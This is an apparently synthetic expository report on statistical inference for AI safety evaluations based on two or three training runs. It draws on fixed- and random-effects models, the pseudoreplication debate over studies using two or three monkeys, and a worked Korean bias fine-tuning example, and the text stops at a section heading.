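# Random- and fixed-effects inference for safety claims from two or three training runs

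## What is being claimed when a few training runs are tested

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and otherwise behave as its developer wants. Training is partly random, so two teams that follow the same instructions on the same data end up with different models, and one may refuse more reliably than the other. Anyone who tests a handful of such models has to decide whether the result applies only to those models or to the training that produced them. Statisticians call the narrower conclusion fixed-effects inference and the wider one random-effects inference. The distinction is much older than language models. Agricultural researchers had to work it out for fields, psychologists for words and neuroscientists for animals.

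In a hypothetical case, a team uses a new safety training method to train three models, each from start to finish. It tests each model on a fresh set of 2,000 harmful prompts drawn from a large pool. The models respond harmfully to 2%, 3% and 7% of their prompts, an average of 4%. If the team reports that the method brings harmful responses down to 4%, its evidence about the method comes from only three training runs, even though it has 6,000 test results.

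Each execution of the training procedure is a training run. It ends in one set of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The recipe is everything the team holds constant between runs: the data, the architecture, the objective and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. What differs is the training seed, a number that fixes the controlled part of the chance, typically the initial weights and the order of the training examples. (A model also uses a sampling seed when it picks its words. That one has nothing to do with training.)

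*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tunes a language model repeatedly, changing only the training seed, which sets the starting values of some small added matrices and the order of the data. The corpus, hyperparameters, number of steps and benchmark stay the same, and the model always writes its most probable next word, so testing adds no randomness. Even so, the variation in scores between runs is roughly twice as large as the error bar that evaluators usually quote.

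A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in a training run, and a single run can produce many. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 165 checkpoints of BERT, an early language model from Google, from only 25 runs. Every run supplied a final checkpoint, and five runs also supplied 28 intermediate checkpoints each. For a question about the recipe, the collection therefore provides 25 independent results.

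### Three claims from the same three numbers

The rates of 2%, 3% and 7% can support three different claims. The first is that these three models respond harmfully to such prompts at about these rates. The second is that a fourth model trained on the recipe will have a rate near 4%. The third is that the mean rate over all the runs the recipe could produce is near 4%. The second claim is the most demanding. Even a team that knew the recipe's average exactly would not know a fourth model's rate, because single runs scatter around the average.

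The teaching notes *Distinguishing random and fixed factors* (2018) reproduce two questions that the statistician Eisenhart proposed in 1947 for sorting such claims. The first is whether the conclusions apply only to the animals in the study, or also to the herds they came from, or to the species. The second is whether a complete repetition of the experiment would use the same animals. For the invented team, the second question is probably easier to answer honestly. Another laboratory repeating the work would train its own models rather than download these three sets of weights, so a paper about the method makes a claim about the herd, which here means all the runs this recipe could produce. The species would be all similar recipes, including those with other data or a larger model, and three runs of a single recipe contain no information about how recipes differ.

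The claim a developer needs depends on what they plan to do next. A developer releasing one of the three models needs only the claim about tested runs, and only for that model. If they release the 2% model, the 7% model does not affect its users, and testing on 2,000 prompts puts the released model's rate somewhere between 1.4% and 2.6%. Once the developer trains again, that claim is no longer enough, because the old test results are then being used to predict how an untested model will behave.

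A paper that proposes a training method needs the claim about the method's average across training runs. Sellam and colleagues distinguish a model artifact from the procedure that made it, and they note that most published results rested on a small number of released sets of weights. A reader who plans to use the method only once will also want to know how the next run is likely to turn out.

A regulator's needs are mixed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, specifies that "model" means a single model version in comparisons between models, which corresponds to the claim about tested runs. But the chapter also has fewer requirements for a provider whose new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For instance, the provider can skip independent external evaluation of that model. To qualify,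 the new model must score no higher than the reference on capability benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and must have no known difference in propensities or safety mitigations that would foreseeably raise the risk materially.

Two runs of the same recipe meet that last condition almost automatically until somebody tests both. If the invented prompts had concerned chemical weapons, the 7% model could have passed as similar to the 2% model because they shared a recipe, and the regulator would in effect have accepted a claim about the next run. The chapter does require a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty, such as measurement error. Here the margin would have to cover the five-percentage-point gap between runs.

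### Why more prompts do not help much

A small model separates the two sources of chance. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if run $i$ responds harmfully to its prompt number $j$, and 0 if it does not. Then

$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + e_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the recipe's average rate, $a_i$ is the distance between run $i$'s true rate and that average, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder, which depends on the particular prompt and the particular response. The variance of the $a_i$ is the between-run variance, $\sigma_a^2$. The variance of the $e_{ij}$ is the within-run variance, $\sigma_e^2$. If all the draws are independent, the average over $k$ runs with $n$ prompts each has the variance

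$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{kn}.$$

The number of prompts appears only in the term on the right. Nothing but additional runs will shrink the term on the left.

The example gives estimates of both quantities. The sample variance of 2, 3 and 7 is 7, in squared percentage points. Part of that is testing error, since even three identical models would not have scored exactly alike on finitely many prompts. Gelman (2005) explains in *Analysis of Variance* that the variance between estimates is, on average, the variance between the true values plus the estimation variance. The within-run variance for a single prompt is about 379, so with 2,000 prompts the estimation variance is about 0.19. Subtracting that from 7 leaves 6.81 as the estimated variance between runs. If these estimates were right, other designs would perform as follows.

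| Runs | Prompts per run | Between-run term | Within-run term | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 2.27 | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2.27 | 0.06 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 2.27 | 0.01 | 1.51 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

Using ten times as many prompts would reduce the standard error by about one percent, while spreading the same 6,000 prompts over twelve runs would cut it nearly in half.

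An industrial example from Gelman has the same structure. An experimenter tries four treatments on twenty machines, five machines to a treatment, and applies the treatment six times on each machine. Averaging a treatment's thirty measurements directly gives the same result as averaging within each machine first and then over the five machines. But the standard error has 29 degrees of freedom if it is computed from the thirty measurements, and four if it is computed from the five machine averages. If there is any chance that machines differ, the standard practice is to use the machine averages. Using the thirty measurements would be pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as though they were independent units.

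The claim about the tested runs covers only those runs, so differences between them add no error. Only the within-run term counts, and the 95% interval for the runs' average is 3.5% to 4.5%. For the recipe's average, both the within-run and between-run terms count, and three runs give two degrees of freedom for estimating the spread. The usual t-interval is 4% plus or minus 6.6 percentage points for the recipe's average and plus or minus 13 points for the next run.

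Both of these intervals reach below zero, which is impossible for a rate and a sign that the normal approximation is poor here. A calculation on the log-odds scale avoids the problem and gives 0.7% to 16% for the recipe's average and 0.1% to 50% for the next run. Three runs are far too few to show which scale fits better, so the upper limits are not very reliable. On either scale, though, an interval one percentage point wide has grown to more than ten points wide, with no change in the data.

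The estimate of between-run variance is also imprecise. The estimated standard deviation across the three runs is about 2.6 points, but its 95% interval extends from 1.4 to 17. With two runs, the interval would extend from less than half the estimate to about thirty times it. Gelman discusses the case of two units with a great deal of data on each, where the analyst knows both units accurately but can say little about others from the same batch.

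A team also cannot safely rely on a similar recipe to estimate how much the training seed matters. *No Safe Dose* (2026) studies how unsafe images in the training data affect image generators. For two of its recipes, one with 1.21% unsafe training images and one with none, the experimenters trained five models each. Every model generated 10,000 images under each of five sampling seeds, giving 25 measured rates of unsafe output per recipe. The training seed accounted for 6% of the variance in those rates for the recipe with unsafe images. For the recipe without them, it accounted for 55%, largely because two of the five runs settled at lower rates.

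The 95% interval for the clean recipe, 16.7% to 18.8%, is as wide as it would be if all 25 rates were independent. But the rates come from five runs, and an interval that accounts for this would extend from about 15% to 20.5%. That is still below the other recipe's 21.5% to 22.1%, so the finding that unsafe training data raise the unsafe rate holds, but by a smaller margin.

### Fixed and random, by which definition

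The words "fixed" and "random" need some care, because the literature does not agree on them. Gelman collected five definitions and found them incompatible:

- An effect is fixed if it is constant across individuals and random if it varies.
- An effect is fixed if it is interesting in itself and random if the interest lies in the underlying population.
- An effect is fixed if the sample exhausts the population and random if the sample is a negligible part of it.
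- An effect is random if the analyst assumes that it is the realised value of a random variable.
- An effect is fixed if the analyst estimates it by least squares, and random if the analyst uses shrinkage, which pulls the separate estimates toward a common mean.

Whether the three invented runs are random or fixed depends on the criterion, which is why people talk past each other. The runs are random by the criterion of variation, since their rates differ. They are random by the criterion of exhaustion if the recipe could produce countless other runs, and fixed if the developer regards these three as all there will ever be. The answer by the criterion of estimation depends on which routine the analyst used.

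Under the definition by interest, the label can change from fixed to random while the data and the design stay the same. Gelman gives the example of a study of five medical treatments that are, as far as anyone knows, the only ones in existence, so their effects are called fixed. If the five then turn out to belong to a large family of possible treatments, the researchers will want to call the effects random. In Gelman's framework, this changes neither the estimates for the five nor the estimated variance, but the variance can now also be used to describe treatments that nobody has tried.

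Gelman prefers the terms "constant" and "varying" effects to "fixed" and "random" effects. In his blog post *Why I don’t use the term “fixed and random effects”*, he also warns against assuming that adopting one definition of the terms implies the others. For example, an effect that is interesting in itself does not have to be estimated by least squares.

From here on, this report uses the definition by interest, which is the useful one for safety claims. Fixed-effects inference applies only to the runs tested, however many prompts each received. Random-effects inference applies to a population of runs and treats the tested runs as random draws from it. (Stroup's textbook on mixed models, which the 2018 teaching notes excerpt, uses the more descriptive names "narrow" and "broad" inference.) The definition specifies only what the analyst is trying to learn, and it is debatable whether anyone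 really draws training runs from a population.

### Prompts are a sample too

So far the prompts have come from a large pool, with a fresh draw for each run. The choice of prompts is a second source of chance, and researchers first noticed its importance elsewhere. In 1973 Clark described what he named the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment behind it. One experimenter believes that response time, for example, is higher for nouns than for verbs, and another believes the opposite. Each tests participants on a random set of words and gets a significant result supporting his own view. Both results can be correct for the words tested, but they don't establish anything about nouns and verbs in general, because both experimenters left the variation between words out of their error estimates.

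The correction spread slowly. Cronbach, quoted in *Educational Measurement* (2026), recalled that test theorists began to write generally about sampling items as well as persons after a 1955 paper by Lord. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found that brain-imaging research still universally failed to model the variation between stimuli in a way that allows generalisation, so its conclusions technically held only for the exact faces or words in each study. The remedy in psychology and linguistics has been the mixed-effects model, which contains both fixed and random effects, according to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-examination of a mathematics benchmark.

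Researchers now apply this remedy to prompts when they evaluate language models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some pairs of the 22 models studied may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

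Sometimes only the benchmark itself matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions a driving test whose questions are public. Wang argues that in most evaluations we care about the ability the questions test, so the error has to include the randomness in which questions were chosen.

This work usually treats the model as fixed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explicitly treats "model" as a fixed effect and "question" as a random one. That is right for choosing between released models, but it doesn't support conclusions about the training recipe because it has no term for other runs the recipe could have produced.

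Studies can also make the opposite omission. Wang objects to studies that retrain with several seeds, score every run on the same questions and call the resulting spread the noise. That spread does not measure how much the scores would have changed with other questions.

Generalising over both takes one more term in the model. Suppose the invented team had given the same 2,000 prompts to all three runs, as most evaluators would. A prompt that gets a harmful response from one model will then tend to get one from the others, and the errors are no longer independent across runs. Let $b_j$ stand for how dangerous prompt $j$ is to runs of this recipe in general, and $c_{ij}$ for what is left over. Then

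$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{kn}.$$

Increasing the number of prompts or runs reduces only the corresponding term. In the invented case, with 2,000 prompts, the prompt term is at most about 0.19 and the run term is 2.27, so the run term dominates. With a few dozen prompts, the prompt term could dominate instead.

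The formula assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that, to meet this assumption, different wordings of one prompt must keep the same task, inserted content, answer format and scoring, so that every wording measures the same thing. Similarly, runs must share a recipe.

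Both terms matter in a study by Sellam and colleagues, who measured gender bias as the correlation between a model's handling of pronouns for 60 occupations and the actual shares of women and men in those jobs. Across their 25 BERT runs, the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, while accuracy on the same task hardly varied, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points. Stable capability scores therefore do not guarantee that behaviour relevant to safety is stable across runs.

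They then tried to reduce the bias with additional training text in which the pronouns were swapped. They used this text both in a short extra stage on top of each existing run and in full training from scratch, again with 25 runs. Full training gave the lower bias, by 0.064. To check whether this difference was more than luck, they used a bootstrap, which resamples the runs and occupations with replacement 1,000 times, recomputes the difference each time, and counts how often its sign reverses.

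Resampling only the runs, with the 60 occupations held fixed, gave a p-value of 0.005. Resampling only the occupations, with the runs held fixed, gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. A researcher who allowed for variation between runs but not between occupations would have reported a clear benefit from the far more expensive procedure. These results came from 25 runs of each kind. With three, the same bootstrap can draw only ten different sets of runs, and in the invented case none of them contains a model worse than 7%.

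## Two or three monkeys

Neuroscientists who record from the brains of monkeys have long used samples of two or three, because monkeys are expensive to keep and slow to train, and laboratories have strong ethical reasons to use as few as possible. They typically record from many neurons in one monkey, repeat the experiment in another, and then draw conclusions about monkeys in general. In *What to do if N is two?*, Fries and Maris (2021) quote a saying from the field: "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth."

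Recent studies still follow this convention. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) reports 75 recording sessions with one macaque and 66 with another, and justifies these numbers by standard practice. *Gamma oscillations provide a stable geometric scaffold for color representation* (2026) studies two Japanese monkeys and also describes two animals as standard. Both designs resemble a safety evaluation of two training runs with thousands of prompts for each. Neuroscientists disagree about what conclusions such a design can support, largely because they disagree about how much one monkey's brain differs from another's.

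### The charge of pseudoreplication

In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) examined the seventeen papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* that used statistical tests. Only three gave enough information to check whether they had counted repeated measurements as independent, and two of those appeared to have done so.

Christopher Fiorillo and colleagues recorded from two macaques and compared firing rates between conditions. They pooled both monkeys' neurons, using 42 in one comparison and 62 in another. Lazic objected that neurons in one brain share genes, history and environment, and may be wired to each other, so they will respond more alike than neurons from two different brains. Lazic concluded that with two animals, researchers can do little more than describe what they saw.

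In a simulated example, Lazic draws two rats from a population whose true mean on some measure is 50, and measures each rat ten times. Treating the twenty measurements as independent gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2 and a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the hypothesis that the mean is 50, so an analyst would confidently reject a true hypothesis. Using the two rats' averages instead gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4 and a p-value of 0.287. This interval contains the true mean, but it is so wide that the analyst learns almost nothing about the population.

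In a reply printed alongside the article, Fiorillo pointed out that the criticism applied to virtually all of primate neurophysiology, which had nevertheless made substantial progress with two monkeys per study. Fiorillo argued that this was possible because brains vary relatively little in most of the phenomena the field has examined. The usual standard was also stricter than Lazic implied, since researchers were expected to show significance in each monkey separately. Fiorillo had done that, and had combined the data during peer review for simplicity. The paper's most important effect had not been tested for significance because it was so large.

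Fiorillo also argued that statistical independence depends on what the researcher knows. Neurons in one brain may well be connected, but a researcher who does not yet know how their firing rates are related can rationally treat them as independent.

That last argument is weak. Not knowing how neurons are related makes them exchangeable within a monkey, but not independent. If twenty neurons in one monkey respond strongly to a drop of juice, most researchers will expect the next neuron in that monkey to respond strongly too, and will be a little less sure about a neuron in another monkey. That difference is the dependence Lazic meant.

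The argument about low variation is much better. In the notation used for training runs, the claim is that the between-animal variance $\sigma_a^2$ is close to zero. If so, the term $\sigma_a^2/k$ is negligible even when $k$ is two, and counting neurons does little harm. But two monkeys cannot confirm this, and neither could two training runs. The evidence has to come from other experiments, and Fiorillo cites only the general progress of the field as support.

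### What a test across two animals requires

Fries and Maris do not object to pooling neurons, provided that researchers limit the conclusion to the animals they recorded from. Suppose researchers record 60 neurons from one animal and 40 from another and run a single test on all 100. The result applies to a population of neurons of which 60% belong to the first animal and 40% to the second, and it does not extend to a third animal. If they pooled neurons from ten animals, the conclusion would still cover only those ten.

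For a claim about animals in general, the researcher has to test across the animals' averages, as with the machines in Gelman's example. For a comparison of two conditions, the usual statistic is

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,M}{s},$$

where $N$ is the number of animals, $M$ is their average effect and $s$ is the standard deviation of the effects across animals. Two animals are enough to compute it. They are very rarely enough to get a significant result.

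In Fries and Maris's example, both animals' neurons fire at 10 spikes per second in the first condition. In the other condition, the first animal's rate doubles, an increase of 100%. Let the second animal's increase be $x$ percent. Then $M = (100+x)/2$ and $s = |100-x|/\sqrt{2}$, so that

$$T = \frac{100+x}{|100-x|}.$$

With two animals there is one degree of freedom, so $T$ must exceed 12.706 to be significant at the 5% level. Solving for $x$ gives a range of 85.4% to 117.1%. Fries and Maris give 85% to 115%, so their upper end is slightly too low.

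An increase of 200% in the second animal would ordinarily seem stronger evidence that the condition matters, yet it gives $T = 3$ and a p-value of 0.20. A difference between the two effects raises the p-value because, with two animals, it is the only information about how much animals vary. A third animal helps considerably. If the first two both show an increase of 100%, the third can show an increase anywhere between 43% and 191% and the result will still be significant at the 5% level.

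The sign test avoids the problem by counting only the direction of each animal's change and ignoring its size. If the condition had no effect, each animal would be equally likely to go up or down. Four animals would then all move in the predicted direction with probability 1/16, or 6.3%, and five with probability 1/32, or 3.1%. Significance at the 5% level therefore requires at least five animals, or six if the researcher did not predict a direction. Fries and Maris also say that a t-test needs at least five animals when the average effect equals the standard deviation across animals. That minimum assumes a predicted direction, and it rises to seven without one.

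### A lower bound on typicality

Researchers often care less about the average size of an effect than about whether most animals have it. Brain-imaging researchers separated these two aims in the 1990s, when their studies were small. Friston, Holmes and Worsley (1999), in *How many subjects constitute a study?*, distinguish the "average" characteristics of a population from its "typical" ones. Claims about averages need random-effects analysis and larger groups. For claims about what is typical, they consider a conjunction analysis of relatively few subjects adequate.

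In a conjunction analysis, the researcher tests for the effect in each subject separately, with the direction specified in advance, and counts the significant results. Friston, Holmes and colleagues explain in *Multisubject fMRI Studies and Conjunction Analyses* (1999) that significant results in every subject support the conclusions that every subject studied showed the effect and that at least a certain proportion of the population would have shown it.

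To calculate that proportion, let $g$ be the typicality, the share of the population that has the effect. Let $a$ be the test's false-positive rate within one animal, and $b$ its sensitivity, the chance that it detects an effect that is present. A randomly drawn animal gives a significant result with probability $bg + a(1-g) = a + (b-a)g$. The term $bg$ is the probability that the animal has the effect and the test detects it, and $a(1-g)$ is the probability that the animal lacks the effect and the test gives a false positive. If the animals are independent draws, the probability that all $N$ give significant results is $(a + (b-a)g)^N$.

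When the effect is rare, an unbroken row of significant results is unlikely. The lower bound is the typicality at which the probability of such a row is exactly 5%:

$$0.05 = [a + (b-a)g]^N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{0.05^{1/N} - a}{b-a}.$$

Fries and Maris set $a = 0.05$ and $b = 1$. For two animals, the square root of 0.05 is 0.224, and the bound is (0.224 − 0.05)/0.95, or 18%. For three animals, the cube root is 0.368 and the bound is 34%. The bound reaches 50% with five animals, 70% with nine and 90% with thirty, provided every animal shows the effect.

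The sensitivity is set to 1, although no test detects every real effect, because a lower value raises the bound without any additional evidence. If a test detected only 22.4% of real effects, two significant results out of two would put the lower bound at 100% just because the test was poor. The choice matters most for three significant results out of three, where the bound passes 50% once the assumed sensitivity falls below about 69%.

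Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, use the same model but interpret its estimate as the share of the population that would give a true positive result in this particular experiment, rather than the share that has the effect. An animal whose effect is too small for the experiment to detect isn't counted. This removes the difficulty because the sensitivity drops out of the formula, and the result is a lower bound on the share of animals that have the effect.

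They also show that typicality can be high when the average effect is zero. In one of their simulations, the true effects of 50 people scatter around an average of zero, and each person completes 500 trials. A test of the average correctly finds no effect, but 32 of the 50 people individually show a significant effect, some positive and some negative, and the estimated typicality is 62%. A test of the average therefore doesn't test whether individuals are affected. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, list deep neural networks among the units the method can cover.

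Fries and Maris propose 50% as the lowest useful typicality, since an effect should be present in at least a simple majority of animals before anyone describes it as a feature of the species. By that standard, two or three animals are not enough for a useful conclusion about the population. They argue that if the conclusion can only cover the animals studied, one animal serves as well as two, and journals should accept papers based on one. They estimate that accepting such papers would at least halve the number of animals in most of these studies.

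Five animals are also a bare minimum. If one animal fails to show the effect, a 50% bound requires eight animals instead of five. Even if 90% of all monkeys have the effect and the test never misses it, all five will test positive only 61% of the time.

### Two out of three

Laurens, who works at the same Frankfurt institute as Fries, defended the traditional practice in *The statistical power of three monkeys* (2022). The defence covers only basic yes-or-no findings, such as whether a region of the brain contains a certain type of cell. Quantities such as average body weight need larger samples. For yes-or-no findings, Laurens assumes that most animals will give the same "representative" result and that the rest are "outliers". An outlier might have unusual anatomy or might have solved the task in its own way, or the experimenter might have misplaced the electrode.

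The researcher then tests $M$ animals and accepts any result that appears in at least $N$ of them, a rule that Laurens calls N-out-of-M. Suppose 10% of animals are outliers, all of the same type. A study of one animal gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A study that requires two animals to agree gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time, but it is inconclusive 18% of the time because the animals disagree.

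With three animals and a majority rule, the study always reaches a conclusion. It goes wrong if exactly two of the three are outliers or if all three are, which has probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028.$$

An error rate of 2.8% is well under the usual 5%. The researcher can get the same rate by testing two animals and adding a third only when their results conflict, which uses 2.18 animals on average.

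Laurens also tries a less favourable case, in which 20% of animals are outliers of three types (10%, 5% and 5% of animals). Two outliers now mislead the researcher only if they are of the same type. The error rate stays at about 4%, and another 6% of studies are inconclusive. Laurens concludes from examples like these that two out of three is a good compromise across a wide range of assumptions.

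In *Would you agree if N is three?*, Psarou, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2025), who include Fries and Maris, dispute how wide that range is. The majority rule has an error rate of 10.4% if 20% of animals are outliers of a single type, and 6.8% if the 20% splits into types of 15% and 5%. With one type of outlier, the error rate stays below 5% only if at least about 87% of animals are representative. But they argue that a researcher who already knew that so many animals were representative would need only one animal to identify the representative result.

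The argument is slightly overstated, because the additional animals do reduce the error. When 87% of animals are typical, a single animal misleads the researcher 13% of the time and a majority of three less than 5% of the time. The reduction is never large, though, peaking at 9.6 percentage points when about 21% of animals are outliers and shrinking when outliers are much rarer or much more common. Researchers cannot decide on statistical grounds alone whether it justifies using two more monkeys.

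Psarou and colleagues also apply conjunction analysis to the majority rule. When two out of three animals show an effect, the lower bound on its typicality is 9%, compared with 18% for two out of two. These bounds come from one-sided intervals, and with two-sided intervals they fall to 5% and 11%. Psarou and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes results from two or three animals also publish the bound, so readers know they can only count on the next animal showing the effect with a probability of at least 9% or 18%.

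Both camps use the same equation. A result with frequency $q$ in the population appears in at least two of three animals with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$, which equals 5% when $q$ is 13.5%. Laurens would read 13.5% as the highest frequency of outliers at which the majority rule is acceptable. In a conjunction analysis, it is the lowest frequency compatible with seeing the result in two of three animals, and allowing for false positives lowers it to 9%. Laurens had already noted that the two approaches do not conflict mathematically.

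They disagree about whether a low bound is useful. Laurens calculates that, ignoring false positives, one animal shows that a result holds for at least 5% of the population, and two show that it holds for at least 22.4%. Laurens argues that a finding that holds for more than one animal in five can't be a one-off error or a rare abnormality. That is true, but most papers based on two monkeys make much stronger claims.

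### One talking dog

Sometimes a researcher doesn't even need to show that an animal is "not a freak". Fries and Maris end their paper by asking how many talking dogs an editor should require before publishing a report of one. If everyone believes that no dog can talk, one talking dog refutes that belief. Fries and Maris call this an existence proof. According to the blog post *Phantom limbs* (2010), the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran made the same point with a pig that speaks English and a sceptic who foolishly asks to see another.

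The global null hypothesis is that no animal has the effect, which means typicality is zero. The majority null hypothesis is that fewer than half of all animals have it. A single animal can refute the global null, and Psarou and colleagues acknowledge that this is a conclusion about the population. Refuting the majority null takes at least five animals.

The table shows how differently the same results bear on the two hypotheses, assuming a false-positive rate of 5% and perfect sensitivity. The last column gives the Bayesian probability that most animals have the effect, for someone who initially considered every typicality from 0% to 100% equally likely.

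| Animals showing the effect | Lower bound on typicality | p-value, global null | p-value, majority null | Probability that most animals have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0% | 0.05 | 0.53 | 73% |
| 2 of 2 | 18% | 0.0025 | 0.28 | 86% |
| 2 of 3 | 9% | 0.0073 | 0.54 | 65% |
| 3 of 3 | 34% | 0.0001 | 0.14 | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 53% | 0.0000003 | 0.04 | 98% |

Finding the effect in two animals out of two is strong evidence that it exists but poor evidence that it is common. The last column is more favorable to the tradition than Psarou and colleagues are, since a second success roughly halves the probability that only a minority of animals show the effect. But this result depends entirely on the starting assumption, which data from two animals can hardly correct. The column also counts against the majority rule, because two successes in three animals are weaker evidence that most animals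 show the effect than one success in one animal.

An existence proof depends on the strength of the evidence from one animal. A talking dog would be convincing without a significance test. A small difference in firing rates with a p-value of 0.04 is much weaker evidence, because one monkey in twenty would produce such a result by chance even if no monkey had the effect. Psarou and colleagues answer that researchers can demand a smaller p-value within the one animal, without using more monkeys. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to their analysis in advance, gives some further protection against false positives. However, *Balancing scale and depth* (2026) points out that preregistration doesn't fully address whether the result generalises to other individuals.

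A smaller p-value also doesn't rule out errors that affect every measurement in the animal. If the electrode is in the wrong region, ten thousand more trials will only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong result. An experimenter who implants a second electrode in a second animal has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. This is probably the best reason to use a second monkey, and it applies even when the researcher claims only that the effect exists.

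In *Anecdotal Experiments*, the philosopher Mike Dacey (2020) examines how researchers slide from showing that some individuals have an ability to claiming that the ability is general. He discusses a well-known experiment on chimpanzees' memory for numbers. Six chimpanzees began the training, and four learned to handle the five numerals used in the main test. But the published comparison set individual chimpanzees against the average of a group of humans, and the claim that young chimpanzees outperform adults seems to rest on the best young chimpanzee, Ayumu.

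According to Dacey, Ayumu's performance shows that some chimpanzees can do the task and suggests that the task doesn't require language. It doesn't show what chimpanzees in general can do. Selecting the best performer invalidates an inference about the species, but not the claim that such a performance is possible.

Existence proofs can matter for safety too. In the invented example with harmful response rates of 2%, 3% and 7%, the third run is enough to show that the recipe can produce a model that bad. The first run shows that the recipe can also produce a model with a rate near 2%, but this is little reassurance to someone about to train another model, because its rate could be higher.

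### What each side assumes about variation

The calculations reflect different views of how monkeys vary. Fiorillo thinks brains are nearly alike in the respects that the field studies. On that view, two monkeys are plenty, and the second is mainly a check on the experimenter. Lazic says an analysis has to estimate how much monkeys differ, which is barely possible with two animals, but makes no claim about how large the differences are.

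Laurens assumes that animals fall into types, with one type dominant and the others rare. This is reasonable for a brain region that either contains a kind of cell or does not, but less so when no type is dominant. In one of Laurens's examples, 40% of animals solve a task one way, 40% another way, and the rest are outliers. Laurens counts a study as correct if it identifies either of the two common strategies, and by that standard the two-out-of-three rule succeeds 70% of the time. But such a study would present a strategy as representative when 60% of animals don't use it.

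Fries, Maris and their colleagues make no assumption about typicality before seeing the data. It could be anything from zero to one, which is the main reason they can conclude so little from two or three animals. Their approach is the safest when nobody has studied the phenomenon before. But for a basic response in a well-studied part of the brain, where dozens of earlier monkeys have behaved alike, it leaves out knowledge that most neuroscientists would consider relevant. Someone who relies on that knowledge should cite the earlier monkeys, because those monkeys, not the two new ones, support the general claim.

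Combining studies would be the obvious way to find out how much monkeys vary. Psarou and colleagues encourage this, and ask researchers to publish each animal's results separately, including the many single-monkey data sets that remain unpublished because nobody tested a second animal. Anyone combining studies will have to keep track of individual animals. The two Japanese monkeys in the 2026 gamma study, for instance, had already appeared in the team's earlier publications, so counting two new animals for every paper in a meta-analysis would be pseudoreplication again.

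## Three fine-tuning runs of one model

Someone who fine-tunes a language model three times has the same sample size as a neuroscientist with three monkeys, but can usually measure each model more precisely. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, reports such a case in enough detail to work through by hand. Han trained an assistant to write shorter, plainer Korean, then checked for unintended changes in its behaviour, including how often it guesses the answer to a loaded social question and whether the guess follows a stereotype.

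Han fine-tuned the base model, Qwen3.8-27B, three times with the same settings and the same 519 Korean prompts, each paired with a short rewritten answer. The runs differed in the order of the examples and in the starting values of the small added matrices that the training adjusts.

Han then tested the models on KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark for social bias. In 8,139 of its questions, the accompanying text does not contain the answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". Of the other two options, one fits a stereotype and one goes against it. Each model always gave its most probable reply. The base model chose the stereotyped option for 16.02% of these questions, and the three fine-tuned models chose it more often, by 1.241, 0.565 and 0.663 percentage points.

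### From three numbers to an interval

The mean increase is (1.241 + 0.565 + 0.663)/3 = 0.823 points. One run lies 0.418 above the mean, and the others lie 0.258 and 0.160 below it, so the standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.418^2 + 0.258^2 + 0.160^2}{2}} = 0.365.$$

Dividing by the square root of three gives a standard error of 0.211, and t = 0.823/0.211 = 3.90.

If the true standard deviation were known to be 0.365, a mean 3.9 standard errors from zero would have a p-value of 0.0001. But the 0.365 comes from only three numbers, and three numbers often fall closer together than the population they came from. Student's t distribution allows for that. With two degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value has a simple formula:

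$$p = 1 - \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+2}} = 1 - \frac{3.90}{\sqrt{17.2}} = 0.06.$$

For a 95% interval, the critical value of t is 4.303 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval for the recipe's mean is 0.823 ± 4.303 × 0.211, or −0.08 to 1.73 points, which just includes zero.

A prediction for the next run has to include both the uncertainty about the mean and that run's own deviation from it. The prediction's standard error is $s\sqrt{1+1/3}$ = 0.422, and the interval is 0.823 ± 1.815, or −0.99 to 2.64 points. On this evidence, a fourth run's rate of stereotyped answers could plausibly be a point lower than the base model's, or over two and a half points higher.

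All three tested models gave more stereotyped answers than the base model did. This result is almost certain for these three models on these questions. When Han measured one model twice in the same session, its score moved by 0.013 points.

### Error that all three runs share

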